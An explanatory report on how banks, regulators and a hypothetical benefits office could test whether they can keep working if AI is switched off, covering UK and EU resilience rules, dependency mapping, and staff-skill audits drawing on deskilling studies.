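The agencies ask operators to make sure any process using AI can revert to conventional automation or manual control. They also recommend setting thresholds for returning to systems without AI, for example when the AI's performance drops below a safe level. Operators should negotiate with suppliers over when operators can disable AI features, and should keep an inventory of AI components and everything that relies on them. Staff should learn to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration sensors,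 voltage readings and their own senses.

An operator who followed this advice would be much better prepared for an AI-off exercise. But the advice is voluntary, and it includes no measure of skill.

In one of its examples, a fictional company wants AI to predict failures in an industrial generator 30 days in advance. The company will call the project a success if downtime falls by 25%, maintenance costs fall by 15% and overall equipment effectiveness improves by 10%. It sets no target for what the maintenance crew can do without the AI. Such a target might require the crew to use only conventional instruments to find eight of ten faults that an instructor has planted. Without a target like this, the company could meet all its goals even if the crew forgot how to find faults.

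### Britain's argument over AI stress tests

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. It called on the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests.

The Bank replied on 1 April. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), the deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the accusation and said the Bank was working to include AI scenarios in its cyber and operational testing. Breeden also wrote that financial firms did not yet appear to use advanced AI in a way that endangered the whole system, although the risk could grow quickly.

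The two sides disagreed about urgency, but both were mainly concerned with the trouble AI might cause. The Committee wanted firms to be ready for "AI-driven market shocks", which might happen if many trading agents sold at once. Breeden came closest to discussing the loss of AI by saying that regulators could supervise an AI supplier directly if its failure would threaten financial stability. Such supervision might make a failure less likely, but it would not show how a bank would work during one.

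In November the Bank announced that its 2027 Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST) would include a scenario about frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) describes the subject as threats from advanced AI. The test will examine how firms and the sector as a whole respond to incidents and restore services.

As announced, the 2027 test treats AI as a threat. The Bank has not said that firms will have to manage without the AI they rely on, but it might still ask them to. The test is supposed to cover "AI-related operational disruption", which could include a model suddenly becoming unavailable.

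The Bank has good reason to worry about attacks. *When machines attack* (Yong 2026), a Bank for International Settlements paper, explains that frontier models can find critical vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them autonomously. In May, the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury judged in a joint statement that current models exceed what a skilled practitioner could do in this field.

If criminals attacked through a flaw in an AI model that many banks used, the banks might also have to switch the model off during the attack. The Bank could test for both the attack and the loss of AI by adding one assumption to its scenario, for instance that no firm can use any AI model for 30 days. Firms would then have to say who would do the work the models had been doing.

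The 2026 test may reveal more about the loss of AI, though AI is not its subject. It explores disruption at a cloud provider and other suppliers, according to the Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* page, and the Bank will publish its findings in summer 2027. Many AI services run on cloud providers' computers, so the same disruption could remove them. The findings would be valuable if firms reported which AI systems they had lost and what their staff did instead. If each firm simply moved its models to another cloud, the findings would provide very little evidence of how well staff can work without AI.

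Another Bank exercise studies how shocks spread through financial markets, and AI is one possible subject for the next round, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI’s Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). The current round's scenario already includes a setback to AI's development, but the exercise is meant to test how a severe downturn would affect private markets and the flow of credit. A bank could do well in it without finding out whether its staff still know how to check a payment themselves.

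### The power to stop an AI system

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This is a requirement for control over AI, not for resilience. The overseer must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output, and to halt the system with a stop button or similar procedure. High-risk uses include credit scoring, decisions about public benefits, and safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity.

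The imaginary benefits office would probably need such a button. A supervisor who noticed the AI wrongly refusing claims could then stop it at once. The next morning, the office's 60 staff would face all 10,000 claims, including 3,000 urgent ones. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to know how many of those the staff could settle. The Act does require the office to choose overseers with the competence and training to oversee the AI, but someone who is good at spotting a faulty refusal could still be slow at assessing a claim from scratch.

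Article 14 was originally due to apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits decisions, and to August 2028 at the latest for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Unless that delay became law in time, the article already covers the benefits office. Even when it applies, the article gives the office only the authority to stop the AI system, so the office would need a separate test of whether it can carry on without it.

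### What would still go untested

A tolerance of two days gives the invented bank little reason to find out what would happen in the second month. The PRA treats a tolerance as the limit for a single disruption, so a bank whose payments recovered on day two would have stayed within it. If payments failed again on day 40 because the investigators were exhausted, that failure would breach the tolerance only if it also lasted more than two days. A test that ends when the service is restored would miss the second failure. The FCA requires scenarios of varying duration but doesn't say how long the longest should be. It could ask a bank to produce a staff rota for 90 days without AI, on normal working hours. This would take little effort, and a bank with 40 investigators and work for 400 could not produce one.

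The rules also do little to test skills. A bank has to identify the people behind each important service, so its records would include the 40 investigators. But it doesn't have to check how well they work without the model's explanation of why a payment looks suspicious. If half of them joined after the model arrived and can each check only 20 payments a day without it, the team can check 1,400 a day, not the 2,000 in the bank's plan.

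Most of these tests cover one firm at a time, so the largest gap is in testing what would happen if many firms lost AI at once. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, said that AI was deepening connections across the financial system through shared technologies and providers. Andrew Bailey, who chairs the international Financial Stability Board, had already urged firms to prepare for simultaneous disruption across several firms or shared technology, according to *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026).

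Suppose ten banks use the same fraud model, and each plans to replace it by hiring 100 temporary investigators from the same agency. The agency has 200, so each bank's plan works when that bank tests it alone. But if all ten lost the model at once, they would need 1,000.

CORST puts several firms through one scenario, so it could reveal such a conflict if enough of the affected banks took part. But participation is voluntary, and the Bank of England invites systemic firms in rotation. If only two of the ten banks took part, they would together ask for all 200 of the agency's people, and both would pass.

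## Finding where AI is used and what depends on it

Comparing lists of what each bank's plan needed could have revealed that all ten banks were counting on the same 200 investigators. Making such a list for AI starts with finding where AI is used, which is harder than it sounds.

It is better to start with a critical service and look for AI in each of its steps than to ask each department which AI tools it has. Asking departments produces a list of products, but it doesn't show which of them the public would miss.

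### Following one claim through the office

At the imaginary benefits office, an assessor could follow a single claim from the moment it arrives until the claimant has the money:

1. List every step, and who or what does it now.
2. Mark each step that AI does or shapes. AI shapes a step if, for example, it drafts the letter an officer signs or decides which claim the officer sees next.
3. Imagine removing each AI system, and write down what stops, slows down or gets worse.
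4. Trace who supplies the system, then ask what the fallback itself needs.

Part of the result might look like this:

| Step | What AI does | If that AI disappears | What the fallback needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the medical letters | Picks out diagnoses and dates | Officers read every letter themselves | The original letters, in a form officers can open |
| Sort the queue | Marks the urgent claims | Nobody knows which 3,000 of the day's 10,000 claims are urgent | Written rules for judging urgency, and time to apply them |
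| Check for fraud | Gives each claim a score | Payments go out on time, with more fraud among them | Officers who know the warning signs |
| Decide the claim | Settles 8,500 a day | 60 officers face all 10,000 | Case files, guidance and a working login |
| Pay the claimant | Nothing | Payment continues for any claim that somebody has settled | Nothing new |

The sorting step is easy to overlook because its AI doesn't decide anything about a claimant. But without it, officers have to find the 3,000 urgent claims before they can settle them. At two minutes per claim, sorting 10,000 claims would take about 333 hours. That would occupy 42 of the 60 officers for a whole working day and leave 18 to settle the urgent claims.

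If the office lost the fraud scores, claims would still move at the normal speed, and it might not notice the extra fraud for months. The assessor should therefore record how bad each loss would be and how long it would take anyone to notice it.

The last column of the table can reveal things that are already gone. For instance, when the office first automated the queue, somebody may have rewritten the rules for judging urgency as instructions to the model and thrown away the old staff manual. Officers willing to sort claims by hand could then have no rules to follow.

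Removing one system at a time can also make the office look safer than it is. Suppose the officers have letter-reading software but can also paste letters into a general chatbot. If they lose either one, they can use the other, so each looks dispensable. After removing the systems one at a time, the assessor needs to repeat the steps with all of them removed at once.

Tracing suppliers takes longer because a contract usually names only the company that sold the product. An office's AI letter reader, for example, might come from a small software firm that rents its model from an AI developer, which runs the model on a cloud provider's computers. The office would have to ask the software firm whose model and whose cloud it uses, and get the firm to promise to tell it if either changes.

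### AI that nobody put on the list

An inventory based on purchases will miss AI that comes as part of another product. The benefits office may have bought its document system ten years ago to store and search files. If the supplier adds a feature that summarises each file, the office has a new AI system without buying anything, and officers may stop reading the files.

Financial firms surveyed for the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) expected the risks from embedded or "hidden" models, model complexity and dependence on third parties to increase most over the following three years.

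Suppliers know where the AI in their products is, so the simplest way to find it is to make them disclose it. *Agents of Change* (2026), a report from the British technology trade body techUK, calls for technology providers to be more transparent and for financial firms to do more to map their dependencies. A buyer could go further and use the contract to require the supplier to list every AI feature, give notice before adding one, and state what the product can still do with all of them off. The buyer could then check that statement on a test copy.

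Suppliers won't declare the tools that staff bring in themselves. An officer who is behind on her cases might photograph a letter with her own phone and ask a chatbot what it means. The office would have no contract, invoice or login record of this, and she has a good reason to keep quiet if the rules forbid it. The inventory would wrongly show that she reads letters unaided, so the office could overestimate how much work it can do without AI.

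Network logs will show some of this use, but not use on personal phones. Anonymous surveys would probably find more, especially if managers promised not to punish anyone for their answers. An assessor could also sit beside several officers while they work and ask how they reached each decision. All of these methods can miss some use, so an inventory is best treated as a minimum estimate of the AI in the service.

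### Two models on one cloud

Once the assessor has traced the suppliers, the most important thing to look for is a common dependency, something that both a service and its fallback need and whose failure would disable both.

Suppose the invented bank adds a second fraud model from a competing supplier. Each model is unavailable one day in 100 because of its own faults. If those faults are independent, the bank will lose both models on the same day about once in 10,000 days, or 27 years. Its managers might well stop worrying about how many investigators they have.

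But both companies run their models on the same cloud, which fails on one day in 200. If *p* is the chance that a model fails by itself on a given day, and *c* is the chance that the cloud fails, the chance of losing both models is

$$P = c + (1 - c)\,p^2$$

With *p* = 0.01 and *c* = 0.005, *P* is about 0.0051. The bank will be without both models almost two days a year, about 50 times as often as its managers believed. A third model on the same cloud would hardly help, because *P* can never be lower than *c*.

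Overlaps like this are probably common. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), based on an international survey, found that the top three cloud providers serve more than 80% of industry respondents and that 76% of respondents used OpenAI's models. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) noted that large technology companies increasingly sell both the models and the computing power to run them. A bank that switched to another company's model might therefore still be paying the same company for computing power.

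The bank could protect itself against a cloud failure by insisting that one of the models run on a different cloud. But if both models were American and the US government ordered their makers to cut off foreign customers, the bank would lose both, whichever clouds they ran on. The assessor needs to ask which governments could stop a system as well as which machines it runs on.

A fallback made up of people can also depend on the same systems as the AI it replaces. If the bank's 40 investigators open each payment in a program that runs on the same cloud as the fraud models, a cloud failure will leave them unable to see the payments. If a government order stopped the models instead, the cloud would still be running and the investigators could keep working. The bank needs to know what its investigators depend on before it can say which failures they can cover.

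### What supervisors can see

A bank can trace its own suppliers but can't see what other banks rely on. Supervisors can see this if they collect the information from every firm in a comparable form.

The European Union has gone furthest in requiring firms to record what they depend on. Under DORA, a financial firm must keep a register of information that lists all its contracts for outside IT services and marks those supporting critical functions. For the marked contracts, the EU's 2024 standard forms also require the firm to name important subcontractors and say how hard it would be to replace the supplier and to bring the service back in-house. Supervisors can combine the registers to find suppliers that many firms share. They have since designated 19 technology companies as critical to the EU's financial sector, including the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft,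 according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*.

The register lists contracts, though, and its forms have no category for AI. They sort services into types such as software licences, data analysis and cloud computing, so a bank's document system with a hidden AI summariser would appear as ordinary software.

The UK Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if disruption to its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA then jointly oversee those services. The UK government explained in July 2026, in *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, that they can gather information from the supplier, assess its resilience and enforce rules made for such suppliers. The regulators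 can therefore directly question a company that would have little reason to answer a single bank.

The Treasury has used the power twice. In July 2026 it designated the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. It had found that more than 65% of British organisations relied on these four (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'*). On 17 November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The Treasury expects the number to stay small.

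The list doesn't include OpenAI or Anthropic. It includes Google and Microsoft, which also sell AI models, but regulators oversee only specific systemic services of each designated company, so being on the list doesn't show whether a company's AI models are overseen.

The list may well grow. The regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to charge for the oversight, and their request for data on income from systemic services extends to companies that think they are likely to be designated, as the Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) reported.

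### Why the figures are hard to compare

The Financial Stability Board coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Its October 2025 report suggests indicators for all of them to track, covering the substitutability, criticality and concentration of outside AI suppliers. Roughly, *criticality* is how much a firm's important work would suffer if the supplier failed, and *concentration* is the extent to which many firms depend on the same few suppliers.

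The Board had surveyed its members earlier that year and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. A large majority of respondents collected data on how firms use AI. Many asked firms about AI from third parties, but only a few asked how critical an AI application was or what difficulties firms had with its suppliers.

Part of the problem was that the authorities defined AI differently. Some used the definition in the EU's AI Act or the similar one from the OECD, others had their own, and a few had none. Firms also classified models inconsistently. If two firms buy a model and modify it, one may report it as a third-party model and the other as "internally developed". If half the banks that had adapted the same company's model reported it as their own, a supervisor would count only half of those banks as dependent on that company.

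Collecting the data is also expensive. Fewer than half the respondents collected it every year, and none collected it more often. Most of the firms' reporting was voluntary, so the firms that answered may differ from those that didn't. AI suppliers are often outside a financial supervisor's authority.

Criticality may be the hardest of the three to measure. The Board observed that judging it takes a deep understanding of how AI interacts with a firm's operations, and that surveys alone may not be enough. For example, a manager at the benefits office filling in a form would probably call the model that sorts the queue a minor convenience, and would learn that it matters more than that only by following a claim through the office.

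### What British firms report

The Bank of England and the FCA have surveyed financial firms about AI four times. They published the latest results on 26 October 2026 in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, and 105 of them completed the full survey.

Third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems that firms reported, up from 33% in 2024. Among the systems that firms rated highly material, meaning those with the greatest impact, the share rose from 35% to 53%.

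In 2024 firms were about as likely to buy an important AI system as any other. By 2026 bought systems were noticeably more common among the important ones. If that reflects a real change, it matters for anyone planning to manage without AI, because a firm that bought a system, unlike one that built its own, may have no employees who understand what it does.

The respondents don't represent the whole sector, and they weren't the same firms in both years. The regulators warned that this difference and changes in the survey's scope limit direct comparisons. The 2024 survey had only 118 respondents, and some of the rise could come from the firms that joined. The figures also count only the AI that firms know they have.

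Firms often have a poor understanding of the AI systems they buy. In 2024, 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used, largely because of third-party models, while 34% said they understood it completely. In 2026, 34% of respondents named limited transparency into external systems as a major constraint on using them. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems.

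The survey also found that the three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the relationships firms reported. This concentration makes it more likely that a firm's main model and its fallback run on the same cloud. The figure doesn't show how many firms have this problem, because a firm could have contracts with all three providers and run its fallback on a different one from its main model.

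Two of the survey's other measures could easily mislead somebody looking for dependence on AI. One is materiality, which the regulators defined in 2024 as a rating of a system's impact. The rating could take into account the number of customers affected and the potential effect on the firm's solvency. A model that sets insurance prices might be highly material but easy to do without for a month, if the insurer can keep charging last month's prices. The benefits office's sorting model might get a low rating even though the office can't meet its minimum without it.

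Low autonomy does not mean low dependence either. Only 2% of the firms that completed the full survey had deployed AI agents with broad autonomy, while 80% used agents to support decisions. The invented bank's fraud model also only supports decisions, but the bank's investigators could not keep up without it.

### Replacing a supplier and replacing AI

Nearly all of these measures concern suppliers. The Board's indicators and DORA's register can help a supervisor find out whether a bank could replace one company's AI with another's. But a bank that could switch suppliers might still be unable to replace the AI with people, and the reverse is also possible.

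The invented bank has 40 investigators and contracts with three makers of fraud models, on three clouds, and it can switch between the models in an hour. A hypothetical rival of the same size depends on one supplier that it couldn't replace within a year, but it has kept 400 investigators and trains them on the old screening program. The invented bank looks far better on substitutability and concentration. But if both had to give up AI, the rival could check all 20,000 payments that the old program flags each day, and the invented bank could check 2,000.

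A bank that tries to improve its score could make itself worse off. It might well pay for a second AI supplier by cutting spending on investigators' salaries, particularly once it has a second model to fall back on. Its substitutability would then rise in the same year that its residual human capacity fell, and a supervisor who looked only at suppliers would record an improvement.

DORA's question about bringing a service back in-house is closer to a question about whether people could do the work, but a bank could again base its answer on running an open model itself.

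One added question, asked about each important service, would close most of the gap:

> If no AI of any kind were available, what percentage of this service's minimum level could your current staff deliver in the first week, and in the third month? When did you last test this, and how?

The words "of any kind" rule out switching to another model. "Already work for you" excludes the agency's 200 investigators, because nine other banks are also expecting them. Asking about the third month shows whether staff can keep up the work or are only managing by working every weekend. If the invented bank must at minimum check everything the old program flags, its answer for the first week would be 10%, or perhaps a little more with overtime.

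Firms would probably be too optimistic, as Ford's suppliers were about their own recovery, so they are also asked when and how they tested their estimate. An answer of "80%, never tested" from a bank is useful because it shows the supervisor that the bank hasn't checked its estimate.

Supervisors told the Board that they preferred to stay neutral between technologies and rely on their existing frameworks, and adding this question, which is about AI alone, would conflict with that. It would also add work to surveys that firms already find burdensome. But the Board's members recommended cutting surveys down to a few high-value questions, and one authority credited its very high response rate to keeping the questions simple. The Bank of England and the FCA could add this question to their next survey and drop one about materiality to make room.

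To know whether it could operate without AI, a bank with 40 payment investigators would need to map where it uses AI and find out how many of the investigators can still judge a payment that no model has flagged.

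## Counting the people who can still do the work

A staffing and skill audit can estimate how much work an organisation could do without AI. The auditor measures how much work one person can do without AI and counts the staff. The auditor then checks how many of them have recently done the work unaided, how many would come to work in an emergency, and whether the written procedures and non-AI tools they would need still exist. These checks can only lower the estimate, so an organisation that stops at the headcount will overestimate its capacity.

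### The benefits office's sum

At the imaginary benefits office, the auditor first measures output. Several officers who still settle some claims by hand each spend a normal working day on old claims, with every AI tool turned off. Old claims are useful because the office already knows the right answers, including those it reached only after an appeal. The officers average 20 claims a day, or one every 24 minutes, while staying within the office's error limits.

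If all 60 staff could work at that rate, they would settle 1,200 claims a day, or 40% of the minimum of 3,000.

But many of the 60 officers have spent the past year approving decisions that AI drafted. The auditor counts an officer as practised only if they have settled at least 20 claims unaided in the past 90 days. Only 24 qualify. Together they could settle 480 claims a day, or 16% of the minimum.

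Some of those 24 won't be available when the AI fails. The auditor phones all 60 staff without warning at 7 a.m. one day in the school holidays and asks who could be at a desk by noon. A third are ill, away, looking after children or not answering. If a third of the practised officers are also unavailable, 16 remain.

| Who counts | People | Claims settled a day | Share of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
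| Everyone on the staff list | 60 | 1,200 | 40% |
| Officers with recent unaided practice | 24 | 480 | 16% |
| Practised officers who can come in on a bad day | 16 | 320 | 11% |
| Staff needed to meet the minimum | 150 | 3,000 | 100% |

As a formula, the share of the minimum that the office can deliver is

$$S = \frac{u \times N \times p \times a}{M}$$

where *u* is the unaided output of a practised officer, *N* is the number of staff, *p* is the share with recent practice, *a* is the share available on a bad day, and *M* is the minimum. Here that is 20 × 60 × 0.4 × ⅔ ÷ 3,000, or about 11%.

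The formula is simple but easy to misuse. If the 20 claims a day came from a random sample of all 60 staff, the average would already include the rusty officers, and multiplying by *p* would count their rustiness twice. The formula also assumes practised officers are as easy to reach as everyone else. If most of them are older staff who now work part-time, fewer than 16 may come in.

If each of the 36 unpractised officers could settle ten claims a day, the office's total on an ordinary day would be 840 rather than 480. The auditor should test some of them to find out whether they can. They could also help sort the queue by hand, which takes 42 people a day on top of the 150 who settle claims.

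The check on procedures and tools is hard to include in the formula because one missing item can stop everyone at once. The auditor can ask an officer to settle one claim using only the staff manual, the case file and a calculator. The manual may predate the last two changes in the law, or the officer's password for the old case system may have expired. Either problem could reduce 320 claims to almost none. Both are easy to fix if somebody finds them before the AI stops running.

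### What a certificate or a logbook can show

Finding out who can still do the work is the slow part of the audit. An auditor could save time by asking the officers, looking up their certificates, or checking when they last worked unaided. An experiment with airline pilots gives some idea of how far an auditor can trust these shortcuts.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator and varied how much automation they had. The pilots' hand-flying held up fairly well. During the arrival, with no autopilot and no display showing them how to move the controls, they strayed off course once in 48 chances and missed an assigned altitude five times in 48.

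The pilots did worse on the thinking tasks. The researchers took away the flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and guides it along the route, so the pilots had to navigate by radio beacon. Seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which a pilot must abandon a landing if the runway isn't in sight, and six failed to fly the published heading afterwards. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without a significant error.

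A benefits officer who has relied on AI for two years can probably still fill in the payment form. The auditor should worry more about whether the officer can still read three conflicting medical letters and decide which to believe.

Certificates would not have revealed the pilots' problem. All 16 said they had received considerable training in radio navigation, so on paper they were qualified. A certificate shows that someone could once do a task, so the benefits office would also need to know when that was.

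Asking people worked better for some skills than for others. None of the pilots said they practised radio navigation even occasionally, which fits their results. Seven said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings, but they did no better than the others when the researchers secretly introduced instrument faults. People may know whether they have practised without knowing how much it helped.

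Recency rules rely on records instead of memory. In the United States, a pilot who wants to carry passengers must have made three take-offs and three landings in the preceding 90 days. Casner and colleagues explain that American pilots can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone under visual rules, but the limit for flying on instruments is six months. They link the difference to research such as a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and then tested them. The pilots' control skills had held up well, but their ability to remember procedures and keep track of position had deteriorated significantly.

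A recency rule is easy to check and hard for staff to dispute, but it may count the wrong activity. The 747 pilots had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year, so they would have passed any rule based on flying hours, even though they had stopped practising radio navigation. An officer who approved 400 AI-drafted decisions last month would look equally busy. The benefits office should count only claims that officers settled with AI off, so its case system has to record which claims those are.

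In a proficiency check, an examiner watches the person do the work. This is slower but gives much better evidence. If the person can use their everyday software, though, the check measures how well they work with AI.

The experiment with pilots came close to the test that the benefits office needs, but it is limited as evidence of lost skill. It had only 16 volunteers, and the co-pilot was told not to point out mistakes, which a real co-pilot would do. Nobody had tested the same pilots before they began using automation, so some may never have been good at the tasks they failed. Casner and colleagues also found that the more often pilots' thoughts wandered from the flight, the more navigation errors they made. This suggests that officers who read the AI's drafts closely may keep more of their skill than those who just click "approve".

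### Taking the AI away

Four Polish endoscopy centres carried out something close to an audit during their ordinary work. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, the centres introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen. For a trial, they used it on some days and not on others, so the doctors regularly worked without it.

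*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% CI 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and only four improved.

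Their figures also show why an auditor needs results from before the AI arrived. The centres found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before they had any AI. In the later period, they found them in 25.3% of examinations with AI and 22.4% without it, although the difference between 28.4% and 25.3% was not statistically significant after adjustment. An auditor with only the later figures would conclude that the AI was helping and might not suspect that the doctors had changed.

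In a letter the journal printed under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommended that hospitals audit performance with and without AI as separate indicators. They also argued that weaker unaided detection isn't necessarily harmful, since doctors who can leave detection to AI may take more care over other parts of the examination. That is a reasonable defence of using AI, but a hospital that has to switch it off still needs to know how well its doctors perform without it.

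The fall may have had other causes. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to examine more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The doctors may have been more rushed, and the researchers had no record of how long they spent looking. The patients may have differed too. The largest falls came at centres that had started with high detection rates, which could partly reflect chance. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. In a reply to the letters, three of the researchers described the work as hypothesis-generating. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill this way.

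A later Norwegian trial found no such loss on average. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after they lost access to it. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres. Among the six experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after its removal. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. Neither group's change from the first phase to the last was statistically significant.

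The Norwegian result is reassuring, but the less experienced doctors did their last examinations well over a year after their first, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. Some of them also did very few examinations in the final phase. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, also describes a reassuring signal, but Pedersen and colleagues point out that learning could hide a loss of skill in such a long study too.

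The two trials also measured different situations. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it and then did 1,521 examinations without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear after the AI is gone. If so, the Polish figures are a better guide to the first days of an outage, and the Norwegian figures to later months of a reversal. An auditor at the benefits office should therefore record the first unaided day separately. If officers settle 12 claims on Monday and reach 20 a day by Friday, the weekly average will overstate what they could do on the first day.

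In autumn 2023, nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classrooms at a large Turkish high school took part in an experiment on learning mathematics with AI, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Over four 90-minute sessions, some pupils practised with plain GPT-4, some with a version that had safeguards to protect learning, and some without AI. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports that when the researchers removed the AI, pupils who had used the plain version did 17% worse than those who had never had it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* that pupils had used it as a "crutch". The safeguards largely prevented the harm, so two offices with equally capable AI could end up with staff who differ greatly in how well they work without it.

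Adults learning at work can have the same trouble. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a software library they had never used. A randomly chosen half had an assistant based on GPT-4o, now an old model. Everybody then took a quiz without AI, and the AI group scored 17% lower. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people would need to check an AI's work. The AI group wasn't significantly faster at the tasks.

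Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four participants who had it write all the code averaged 39%, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so the better learners may have asked better questions. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it measured how much people had learned in an hour, which may be weak evidence of how an experienced officer loses a skill over several years.

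The most useful finding for an auditor may come from the pilot studies. In the first, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about 25% still did. The researchers solved the problem by moving to another recruitment platform, where they could check recordings of participants' screens.

Cheating on this scale could make the benefits office underestimate how many people it needs. Suppose a quarter of the officers tested secretly use a chatbot on their phones and settle 60 claims each, while the rest settle 20. The average would be 30, and the office would conclude that it needed 100 people, rather than 150, to meet its minimum. The auditor should block AI tools on the test computers, keep phones out of the room and record the screens. Promising that nobody will lose pay or promotion over a low score would also help.

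### How often to test again

An audit result gets less reliable as people forget. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (Tatel and Ackerman, 2025) combines 1,344 results from 457 reports on how well people kept a skill they had stopped using. People lost half of what they had gained in training after about 6.5 months as measured by accuracy, 13 months by speed, and 11 months by a mixture of the two.

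Suppose new officers decide 70% of claims correctly before training and 94% after it. If they lose half of that gain, they will decide 82% correctly. They will have kept most of their trained accuracy, but their error rate will have tripled, from 6% to 18%. They may still work at nearly full speed, so an auditor who measured only claims per day could miss the change.

These figures are a rough guide for office work, because the analysis covered skills that involve physical movement. Judging a medical letter is closer to the thinking tasks the 747 pilots struggled with, so officers might forget it faster. But officers who read AI drafts all day still practise part of the job, whereas the 6.5-month figure applies to people who have stopped altogether. Nobody seems to know which effect is larger for benefits claims.

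Testing every three months would be a sensible start. At the steady monthly loss fitted in the analysis, people lose a little under a quarter of their gain in accuracy in three months and almost half in six. The office could test 15 different officers each quarter, which would cover all 60 in a year and take less than half a percent of their working time. After a year or two, its own results would be a better guide than the 6.5-month figure, and it could adjust how often it tests.

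A yearly test wouldn't keep anybody practised under the 90-day rule. Each officer would need about one day of unaided work a quarter, or roughly 2% of the office's working time. If that keeps people at 20 claims a day, all 60 officers would count as practised, and the office's figure would rise from 16% of the minimum to 40%. The quarterly tests would show whether officers maintain that pace.

### Where the numbers mislead

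The office could average 20 claims a day per officer and still depend on very few people. Suppose four of the 24 practised officers have 30 years' experience and settle 50 claims a day each, while the other 20 settle 14 each. The total is still 480. If the four retire in the same summer, the office will lose one sixth of its practised officers and more than 40% of its output, leaving it with 280 claims a day, or 9% of the minimum. The auditor should report both the average and how many claims the office could settle without its few most productive officers.

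Averages over time have the same weakness. In the Norwegian trial, five of the 13 doctors found polyps more often after the AI was removed than before it was introduced, six found them less often and two stayed about the same. One experienced doctor's detection rate fell from 36.1% to 28.5%, although the average for experienced doctors barely changed. Some of this will be chance, but a hospital that looked only at the group average would have no reason to check on that doctor.

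One day's work gives a rough idea of an officer's speed, but it is too small a sample to judge accuracy fairly. An officer who wrongly refuses one claim in 50 has about a two-in-three chance of getting through 20 claims without a wrongful refusal. The office can combine all 15 officers' results to estimate its overall error rate, but it shouldn't judge any one officer's accuracy by a single day's results.

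Staff may also practise for the test. If the auditor announces a test on housing claims for 1 March, a sensible manager will arrange a refresher course on the subject in February. The officers will do well, but their results will show little about how they would handle a disability claim in June.

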